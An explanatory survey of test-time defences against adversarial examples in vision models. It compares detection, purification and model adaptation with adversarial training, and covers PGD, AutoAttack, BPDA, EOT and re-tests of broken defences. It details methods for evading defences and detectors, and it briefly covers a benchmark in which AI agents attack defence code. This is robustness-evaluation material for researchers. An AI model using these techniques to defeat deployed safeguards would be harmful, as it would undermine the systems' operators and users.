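# Test-time defences against adversarial examples in vision models, compared with adversarial training

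## Adversarial examples and the two places to defend against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. With images, the change is usually a small adjustment to very many pixel values. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second picture that people cannot tell from the first. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that images altered to fool one network tended to fool others, even networks trained on different data. An attacker may therefore succeed without access to the target model.

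Engineers can defend an image classifier before it is used or when an image arrives. Adversarial training hardens the model before use by training it on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Test-time defences respond to each arriving image by refusing it, cleaning it, or adjusting the model to it. The underlying model without the defence is called the static model. In *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023) use measurements to argue that test-time defences avoid the two main faults of adversarial training, its heavy computation and its failure against unfamiliar attacks.

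### Budgets and accuracies

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the first two formally. Suppose a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and correctly classifies an image x as c. An image z is an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it a class other than c, the distance between x and z is at most ε (the perturbation budget), and z is a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1.

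The meaning of ε depends on which distance is used. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value by up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A change can be within one budget and exceed the other. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and moving every one by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1. This exceeds the L2 budget of 3 that Croce and Hein use for one model trained on ImageNet (a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes). Turning a few pixels from black to white is within that L2 budget but exceeds the L∞ budget of 4/255.

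Two percentages describe a defended model. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that an attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy if it fails to find the worst change within the budget. A low robust accuracy is therefore solid evidence of weakness, while a high one may mean that the defence is good or that the attack was poor.

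### Why a small change is enough

It seems odd that four steps out of 255 should matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain it with the simplest classifier there is, a linear one, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds a change η to the image x, the score moves from w·x to w·x + w·η. The attacker wants w·η as large as possible with no element of η bigger than ε. The best choice is to raise a value by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where its weight is negative, so that every pixel pushes the score the same way. With n values and weights of average size m, the score moves by

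ε × m × n.

For the 224 by 224 image, with weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 4/255, that comes to 0.0157 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 23.6. This is a very large shift, since in logistic regression a score of 0 means even odds and a score of 5 already means a probability above 99%. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its changes mostly cancel. If every weight had size 0.01 and each value went up or down by 4/255 with equal probability, the score would typically move by only about 0.06. The adversarial changes add up because all 150,528 of them move the score in the same direction, and their sum grows with the number of pixels even though the maximum change to each pixel stays the same.

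Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on real data with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under an L∞ budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large, though people can still read the digits. For deep networks, they computed the gradient of the loss (the number that training minimises) with respect to each pixel value, then moved every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, works well on deep networks, and they took this as evidence that such networks are nearly linear. That inference is doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity between an image and its attacked version than in a random direction. The linear case shows that tiny changes to many pixels can fool a model, but it does not settle why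 deep networks fail.

### PGD and training against it

One step is a crude attack when the loss is not linear. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several smaller ones:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Under an L∞ budget only the sign of the gradient counts.
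4. Project back: where a value has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range of a valid image, set it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Return to step 2 until the allotted number of steps runs out.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and therefore that a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand those attacks.

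Their training objective has two parts, one inside the other:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, S for the set of changes that the budget permits, and E for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the change δ that increases the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. The method takes a lot of computation because it runs PGD on every batch.

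Using fewer attack steps in training is also risky. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier against their one-step attack and cut its error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step examples and had no robustness to PGD. They also found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every input. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes, they therefore used a widened network, an L∞ budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255 each. The network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% with ordinary training, and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. If the inner problem is solved, the objective gives a guarantee, but only for changes in S, which the trainer must choose beforehand.

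The 45.8% may overstate the model's robustness, because Croce and Hein found two common ways for PGD to fail. Its fixed step size suits some models and not others. Also, when a network is very confident, the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, shrinks towards zero. Computer arithmetic then rounds it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning for each new model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and the fourth searches at random, using the model's output scores but no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of the four succeeds. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy loss, but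 40.22% under the whole suite.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models and found that all but one were less robust than their creators had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell by only three points, from a previously reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Much of adversarial training's reputation comes from results like this.

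The figures have since improved considerably. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On the CIFAR-10 track with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the most robust model has 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. The 98 models on that track average 53.44% robust and 87.49% clean accuracy, and their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

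### Defending while the model is in use

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort defences by when they act in a model's life. They list adversarial training as a defence during training. For when the model is in use, they list detecting adversarial images, purifying them, and dynamic inference, in which the model's response contains some randomness. Croce, Gowal and colleagues study defences that run an optimisation on each input, and divide them into those that purify the image and those that adapt the model. Together, the two schemes give three kinds of test-time defence: detection, purification and model adaptation.

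Detection methods try to identify adversarial images so that the system can reject them. Feature squeezing, a simple example, makes a coarser copy of the image, for instance by smoothing it or storing its colours with fewer bits, and compares the model's predictions on the original and the copy. If the predictions differ by more than a threshold, the system rejects the image as adversarial. Rejected images get no label, so somebody must decide what to do with them, and some clean images will be rejected too.

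Repair, or purification, changes the image before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove the attacker's perturbation while preserving what the image shows. In diffusion purification, the defender adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The classifier itself is unchanged and labels every image.

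Model adaptation changes the model rather than the image. Many image networks rescale their internal activations using averages recorded during training. A defence can recompute those averages from incoming images to adjust the network to inputs it was not trained on. Other defences of this kind alter weights, activations, or the text prompts of models that take both text and images. Sources differ somewhat in how they classify defences. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of defences for models that match pictures to text, separates defences that update parameters during use from those that keep them fixed, and puts purification in the second group.

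None of the three is easy to evaluate with the tools built for adversarial training. RobustBench excludes models that run an optimisation during inference, and Croce, Gowal and colleagues point out that such an optimisation can keep AutoAttack from working properly. The designers of a test-time defence therefore usually measure its robust accuracy themselves, using an attack they chose.

### The argument for test-time defences

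Tsai and colleagues open with the general case before they present their own method, which detects and repairs images with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of a picture. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Adversarial training is expensive.
2. It does not carry over to attacks that were absent from training.
3. Test-time defences avoid both faults.
4. Against the same attacker, test-time defences protect as well as adversarial training does.

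They state the first three but not the last. Without the last, the others don't show which defence to choose, because a defence could need no training and treat every attack alike, yet still stop fewer attacks. "The same attacker" has to mean one with the same budget and the same knowledge. An attack on an adversarially trained model targets the whole defence, since the defence is in the weights, whereas an attack on the static model behind a test-time defence may leave out the part meant to protect it. Tsai and colleagues attack their own method's classifier and autoencoder jointly and conclude that the defence holds, but they give no reason to expect the same of test-time defences in general.

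The argument is older than their paper and is still being made. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced the purifier DiffPure, makes nearly the same case, that most adversarial training protects only against the attack used in training and takes more computation than ordinary training, whereas a purifier works against unseen threats without retraining the classifier. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) says that repairing adversarial images gives robust generalisation across attacks, and *FPT-Noise* (2025) lists long training times, large data requirements and lost accuracy among the drawbacks of adversarial training. Much of the recent advocacy for test-time defences concerns CLIP, which labels an image by finding the text description closest to it. *ATAC* (2025) claims "the superiority of test-time defenses",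 based on tests with PGD attacks across 13 datasets and a comparison with versions of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on a small image set. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) makes the milder claim that test-time defences which need no training are a practical way to protect such models.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine test-time defences with attacks adapted to each. They report that none significantly improved on static defences and that some weakened the underlying model, though they still consider the approach promising. *ADBM* (2024), which itself proposes a better purifier, reports that a stronger attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.83%, from the 71.29% first reported.

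Some researchers who build defences for CLIP have also raised doubts. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) repeats the complaint that adversarial training takes too many resources, but acknowledges that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get round them. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) criticises one leading method for its computing and memory demands and another for its weakness under strong attacks.

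Part of the disagreement is about which attacker a defence should be tested against. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) computes its attacks against plain CLIP and then passes the images to the defence, on the grounds that a real attacker can download the public model but will not know what its operator has added. Croce, Gowal and colleagues assume an attacker who has access to the classifier and any auxiliary networks, and knows what optimisation runs at test time.

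## What the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker can compute a perturbation against the static model alone or against the whole defended system, and this choice can determine whether the defence appears robust. Croce and colleagues re-tested one repair method with a claimed robust accuracy of 51% against an attacker who ignored the repair, and found that its robust accuracy was 4% when the attacker took the repair into account.

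### Four kinds of attack

In an oblivious attack, the attacker does not know that the defence exists. The attacker computes the perturbation against the static model and sends the resulting image to the defended system.

This is a special case of a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one model (the surrogate) and uses it on another. The surrogate can be the static model or an imitation of the defence, which an attacker can build from a rough guess at how the defence works. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses a strict version of the transfer setting, where the attacker has no gradients from the target, sends it no queries and does not tailor the attack to it.

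In a query-based attack, the attacker sends many altered images to the target and uses its outputs to choose what to try next. Some of these attacks need the model's score for every class, while label-only attacks need just the predicted class. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the defence, because the outputs come from the whole system with the defence running.

An adaptive attack is designed against the whole system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model.

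The more familiar terms "black-box" and "white-box" are less reliable. "Black-box" usually describes an attacker without access to gradients, but *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attacker who does not know about the defence but may have the classifier's gradients. A claim of black-box robustness could therefore refer to either of these attackers. In the same paper, a "grey-box" attacker can run images through the defence but cannot compute gradients through it, and a "white-box" attacker can do both.

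If f is the static model and g is a repair step, the defended system computes f(g(x)). An oblivious attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the loss L(f(x + δ), y). The system's robust accuracy depends instead on the change that maximises L(f(g(x + δ)), y), and the attacker's δ may be a very poor approximation of it. Like any attack, an oblivious one gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it does not show how far below that bound the true figure lies.

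Two of the defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested show that accuracy under oblivious attacks does not predict how far it will fall under adaptive ones. Under oblivious attacks, a method based on contrastive learning (which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image) had a reported accuracy of 63.8%, and a method based on consistent labels had 51.0%. Adaptive attacks reduced the first to 58.4% and the second to 3.7%.

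### Obfuscated gradients

An adaptive attacker would normally run PGD on the whole system, which requires the system's gradient. Many defences spoil this gradient, a problem Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They describe three causes. Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others act at random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. A third group run a network many times in a row, and the long chain of multiplications makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. The images that fool the system still exist, but PGD fails to find them.

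Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight levels. A tiny change to a value nearly always leaves the rounded value where it was, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets round this. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which turns the image into a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how much each pixel affected the loss. The attacker leaves the forward pass alone and, on the backward pass only, replaces the troublesome step with a similar one that has a derivative. A repair step should return an image close to the one it received, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. This gives

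∇ f(g(x)) at x ≈ ∇ f at g(x).

The attacker repairs the image, finds which changes to the repaired image would raise the static model's loss, and makes those changes to the unrepaired image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the defence kept 50% accuracy under its creators' own attack but 0% under BPDA. The creators had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and claimed 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for adversarial training alone. The combined model had been trained against the creators' weaker attack rather than BPDA.

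The remedy for randomness is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a random transformation t before classifying, the attacker tries to fool the average result by averaging the gradient over n random draws:

∇ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) × [∇ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ f(tₙ(x))].

The noise in such an average falls with the square root of the number of draws, so 100 draws give a gradient with a tenth of the noise of a single draw. One defence that Athalye and colleagues tested randomly resized and padded each ImageNet image. Its creators reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as a success only if the system misclassified the image in all ten trials.

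EOT takes a lot of computation, and researchers often scale it down when they test their own defences. According to *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025), which proposes a repair method for models that take images and text, the standard version of AutoAttack for randomised defences runs two attacks of 100 steps with 20 draws per step, or 4,000 forward and backward passes for each image. *F3* cuts this to 20 steps and 10 draws, a tenth of the work. *MANI-Pure* (2025) describes its tests as strong adaptive attacks, but runs PGD and BPDA for ten steps, with ten draws for EOT. A shorter attack can leave the measured accuracy too high. Athalye and colleagues argue against artificially limiting the attacker's computing power, because a defence is no more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

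"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists symptoms of obfuscated gradients that a reader can look for in a paper's results. PGD should do better than a one-step attack. An attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses. A larger perturbation budget should increase the attack's success rate, and an unlimited one should bring accuracy to zero, since the attacker can then replace the whole image. If the results break one of these rules, the attack has probably failed and the reported robust accuracy is too high.

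### Two rounds of broken defences

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had just accepted. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, using the threat model from each original paper. One of the seven was PixelDefend, an early repair method that uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one. The attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%, and adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained model made that model no more robust. The other two defences, adversarial training and a variant of it, did not obfuscate gradients, and the researchers could not lower the accuracy claimed for either.

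Researchers responded by testing against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, usually to that of an undefended model. The defences' creators agreed that the attacks worked in every case but one, where they did not reply.

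In some of the original tests, researchers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In others, they gave the attack an objective that it could maximise perfectly without changing the label. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The word "adaptive" in a paper is therefore little evidence that a test was sound, and neither is the use of a respected attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, cites studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based repair because of obfuscated gradients, and others in which PGD with EOT was the better test. It nevertheless uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, for its own comparison with adversarial training.

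*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It makes an exception for adversarial training, but adds that the method scales poorly to large models.

### A defence that cannot change a label

The anti-adversary layer of Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, makes it easy to see how a defence can score well without protecting anything. An attacker changes an image to lower the model's confidence in the correct label. The layer makes a change of its own, to raise the model's confidence in whatever label it has just predicted. If ŷ is that label, the layer computes

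γ = the ζ that minimises L(f(x + ζ), ŷ),

and the system outputs f(x + γ).

If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the static model labels it a dog, the layer takes "dog" as the prediction and adjusts the picture to increase the model's confidence in that label. The system then outputs "dog". The same process leaves correct labels unchanged. Apart from rare numerical errors, the defended system gives every image the same label as the static model, so it has the same adversarial examples and the same robust accuracy.

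Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an adversarially trained static model. The defended model is very confident almost everywhere, which leaves the loss nearly flat and gives gradient attacks and score-based query attacks little information. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, a label-only attack, with 10,000 queries. Accuracy under this attack was 66.6% both with and without the defence layer. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks and measured 86.0% for both models. Because this is so close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%, Croce and colleagues suspect that the attack was run incorrectly or for too few iterations.

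The most effective attack was an oblivious one. Croce and colleagues computed perturbations on the static model and passed them to the defended one, and both models had 63.7% accuracy. Alfarra and colleagues had noted that such transfer attacks would get round the defence, but the 79.2% comes from tests that did not include them. Oblivious attacks are usually too weak, but here the direct attacks were even weaker. A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the strongest attack used to measure it, and which attack is strongest depends on the defence.

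### Nine defences re-tested

For each of the study's nine defences, including the anti-adversary layer, the table gives the claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the re-measured figure, and the accuracy of the static model alone. The static models in the first five rows were already robust, and those in the last four had little or no robustness. The L∞ budget is 8/255 except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255.

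| Defence | What it does when an image arrives | Claimed | Re-measured | Static model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes the image's features through a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| HD | Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary layer | Changes the image to raise confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
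| AID-purifier | Changes the image until a second network rates it as clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive repair | Changes the image to lower a contrastive loss | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Closed-loop control | Adds corrections to the network's activations | 50% (34.5% when re-run) | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Label-consistency repair | Changes the image until two altered copies get similar predictions | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
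| ATLD+ | Moves the image one step towards what a second network rates as clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | Adds noise, removes it with a generative model, and averages ten results | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

All nine claims were too high, and all nine defences made inference slower, by a factor of 2 to 518. None of the five robust models gained anything, and four became weaker, although some of the losses are small. Croce and colleagues tested SODEF and HD on 1,000 images, so the losses of 1.7 and 2.0 points amount to 17 and 20 images. Contrastive repair lost one point in a test that used batches of 50 images instead of the original 512, which may have hurt the defence. AID-purifier lost 5.5 points, which is harder to dismiss.

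The other four defences added some robustness to static models that had almost none. But the best reached 33.7% robust accuracy, well below the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model from 2017 kept under AutoAttack. AID-purifier had a similar result on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The static model's robust accuracy was 10.5%. With the defence, it was 62.0% under oblivious attack, 29.1% under direct attack, and 25.0% when the attack ran for longer. Ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40% on the same data. In their presentation of the study, Croce and colleagues conclude that these defences may give an undefended model some protection, but less than adversarial training.

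Several of the inflated claims came with warning signs. In the original tests of label-consistency repair, a one-step attack was often stronger than multi-step PGD. The closed-loop control paper argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradients were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues approximated them with BPDA, and the same 20 steps of PGD then reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%. The Adaptive Denoising Purification paper used both BPDA and EOT, but BPDA was unsuitable because every step of the defence is differentiable. With the true gradients and 200 random draws per step, accuracy was 33.7% instead of 69.7%.

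The study covers only nine defences on one main dataset. Räber and colleagues offer some evidence in favour of test-time repair. They used image-compression models to repair ImageNet images and tested them against several attacks, including BPDA with either the identity function or a network trained to imitate the compressor. Under the strongest attack they tried, at a budget of 4/255, one compressor kept 34.5% accuracy when the compressor filled in realistic detail and 16.3% when it did not. At 8/255 the figures were 21.2% and 8.6%. They argue that obfuscated gradients do not explain the difference. But their PGD attacks ran for ten steps by default, so a longer attack might lower these figures.

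### How AutoAttack came to send clean images

Some of the overestimates in the table arose because researchers used a transfer attack, running AutoAttack on the static model and testing the defended system on the output. AutoAttack is built to measure the accuracy of the model it attacks, so it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example or when the model already misclassifies the image. On SODEF's static model, it fails for 53.9% of images, so more than half of the images used to attack the defended system were unmodified.

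A perturbation that fails against the static model can still succeed against the defended one. It has usually moved the image closer to being misclassified, and a defence that then alters the image or the model may cause the misclassification. AutoAttack stops once the label has changed, so its successful images may be only just misclassified, in which case almost any disturbance can restore the correct label.

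Croce and colleagues instead ran the self-adjusting PGD on every image and kept the perturbation with the highest loss, whether or not it had succeeded. This lowered SODEF's accuracy under transfer attack from 60.9% to 52.2%, turning an apparent gain of seven points over the static model into a small loss. The same correction lowered the accuracy of contrastive repair from 67.0% to 63.9%, and a properly adaptive attack lowered it further to 58.4%.

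The error matters much less with an ordinary static model, because AutoAttack succeeds on nearly every image. For example, *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tests its repair methods on images that AutoAttack made against a standard ImageNet classifier, and calls this a non-adaptive transfer setting. AutoAttack will have returned few of those images unchanged, but the test is still oblivious.

Croce and colleagues recommend six steps for anyone testing a defence of this kind:

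1. Transfer perturbations from the static model and from other models, including perturbations that failed there.
2. Run query-based attacks, both with scores and with labels only, and check that the defended system does better than the static model.
3. Attack the full defence with a strong gradient method, using several losses and restarts, wherever the gradients can be computed.
4. Where they cannot, use BPDA and try several replacements for the difficult step.
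5. Use EOT if the defence has any randomness, or fix the random seed.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it does more damage than an oblivious one.

The original papers on contrastive repair and AID-purifier both fail the last check, because each reported an adaptive attack that did no more damage than the oblivious one. An attacker who knows more can always use the oblivious attack, so such a result points to a fault in the adaptive attack.

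### Can the testing be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Researchers have since tried using AI agents for these attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a language model receives the code of a defence and has to produce images that defeat it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 tidy versions written as teaching exercises. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, the best single model on the real defences, broke 30% of them.

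An earlier version of the work, by Carlini and colleagues, reports where the agents failed. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form and made 22 of those differentiable. It carried out working one-step attacks on 13 and working PGD attacks on 11. Old software caused some of the failures, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow. Obfuscated gradients also stopped the agents, which did not find a fix when following the gradient did not produce an adversarial example.

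These agents used models from 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. For now, an agent's success is good evidence against a defence, but its failure may mean only that it could not get the code to run. A more modest approach is to automate the checks for obfuscated gradients. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes software that screens for them before it runs any compute-intensive attack, and reports that 92% of its flags were correct. The paper is unreviewed and has a single, independent author, so the figure needs confirmation.

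### When an oblivious test would be enough

Many real attackers may well be unaware of the defence, as *Beyond False Stability* assumes. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but they think a convincing threat model should let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm, and query the model.

An oblivious test is enough only if the operator can keep the defence secret for as long as it is in use. That is difficult with a published method, because an attacker can try the likely candidates and the guess need not be exact. When Croce and colleagues attacked an imitation of HD that ran 5 steps instead of the real 20, the resulting images left the real defence with 61.1% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for images made on the static model. The defence also has to stay secret despite cheap attempts to find a way round it. In the early version of AutoAdvExBench,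 an agent's attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

The operator would also have to prevent attackers from learning by trial and error, since a label-only attack needs no knowledge of the defence. An online service can limit how many images a user sends, and it should easily notice 10,000 slightly different copies of one picture. There is no such limit if the whole system runs on the attacker's own phone or computer.

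A test that uses an oblivious attack, one designed without knowledge of the defence, still needs that attack to be strong. Athalye and colleagues found that a detector that measures how far an image lies from its neighbours missed adversarial images that the static model misclassified with high confidence. An attacker could therefore evade the detector by aiming for high confidence, without knowing that the detector existed.

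If the attacker doesn't know about a test-time defence's repair step, a fair comparison would also hide the adversarially trained model's weights from the attacker. Researchers normally give the attacker full access to those weights, which is a much harder test.

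## Detecting adversarial images

Detection looks easier than repair because a detector can reject an adversarial image without having to recover its correct label. Many researchers turned to detection around 2017, when nobody had managed to classify adversarial images reliably.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each image a score and reject it if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it rejects by mistake. A stricter threshold raises both. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) proposes a detector for models that take images and text, and chooses the threshold on a separate set of clean images to target a false positive rate of 2%.

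Many papers instead report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be nearly useless in practice. Suppose the scores of clean and adversarial images follow normal distributions with equal variance. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 98% then catches 72% of adversarial images, while one with an AUROC of 78% catches only 11%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, which is much closer to what an operator needs to know.

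### What detectors look for

Some detectors alter the image and check whether the prediction changes. The method introduced in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) combines two kinds of coarser copy. Storing colours with fewer bits removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. *Feature Squeezing* reported 99.74% accuracy on a test set that was half clean and half adversarial, according to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). The adversarial images came from the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and from JSMA, which changes a few pixels heavily.

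The Carlini–Wagner attack is a strong attack that searches for the smallest L2 change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports detecting it with 98.80% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

*Feature Squeezing* rightly limited its claims to attacks that ignore the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* optimised images to receive the same wrong label with and without squeezing, which kept the difference between the model's outputs below the detection threshold. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) evaded the detector by using only stronger settings for existing attacks, with little visible distortion.

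The choice of disturbance also matters. *NCCR* (2025) computes its signal with random noise and detects JSMA attacks only modestly well unless its classifier was trained on JSMA images. The paper attributes this to the noise being an L2 perturbation, unlike JSMA's large changes to a few pixels.

Another group of detectors rejects images whose features are unusual compared with those of clean images. Features are the numbers that the later layers of a network compute from an image. One version estimates how densely clean images fill the surrounding region of feature space. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance from an average while allowing for how widely the features normally spread. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector on PGD images made against one network in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*.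 Its AUROC was 92% when they tuned it for the attack and 13% when they did not, which means the untuned detector usually rated clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

Reconstruction error is a third signal. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it. If it was trained only on clean images, it should rebuild adversarial images less accurately, so the size of the error can serve as the score. Tsai and colleagues use a masked autoencoder in this way. An attacker who has the autoencoder can include its error in the attack's objective and search for an adversarial image that the autoencoder rebuilds accurately.

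Detectors for CLIP use changes in its image features. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adds padding around the image and compares the features before and after. Padding hardly changes the features of clean images but changes those of adversarial images a lot, so the detector flags an image if the cosine similarity between the two sets of features is 0.8 or less. An earlier CLIP defence relies on nearly the opposite observation, that slight noise changes the features of adversarial images *less* than those of clean ones. Both can be true because padding and noise are different disturbances, so a larger change in features is hardly a fixed property of adversarial images.

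### How ten detectors failed

Carlini and Wagner tested the assumption that adversarial images differ intrinsically from natural ones. The assumption failed when they evaded all ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose detectors.

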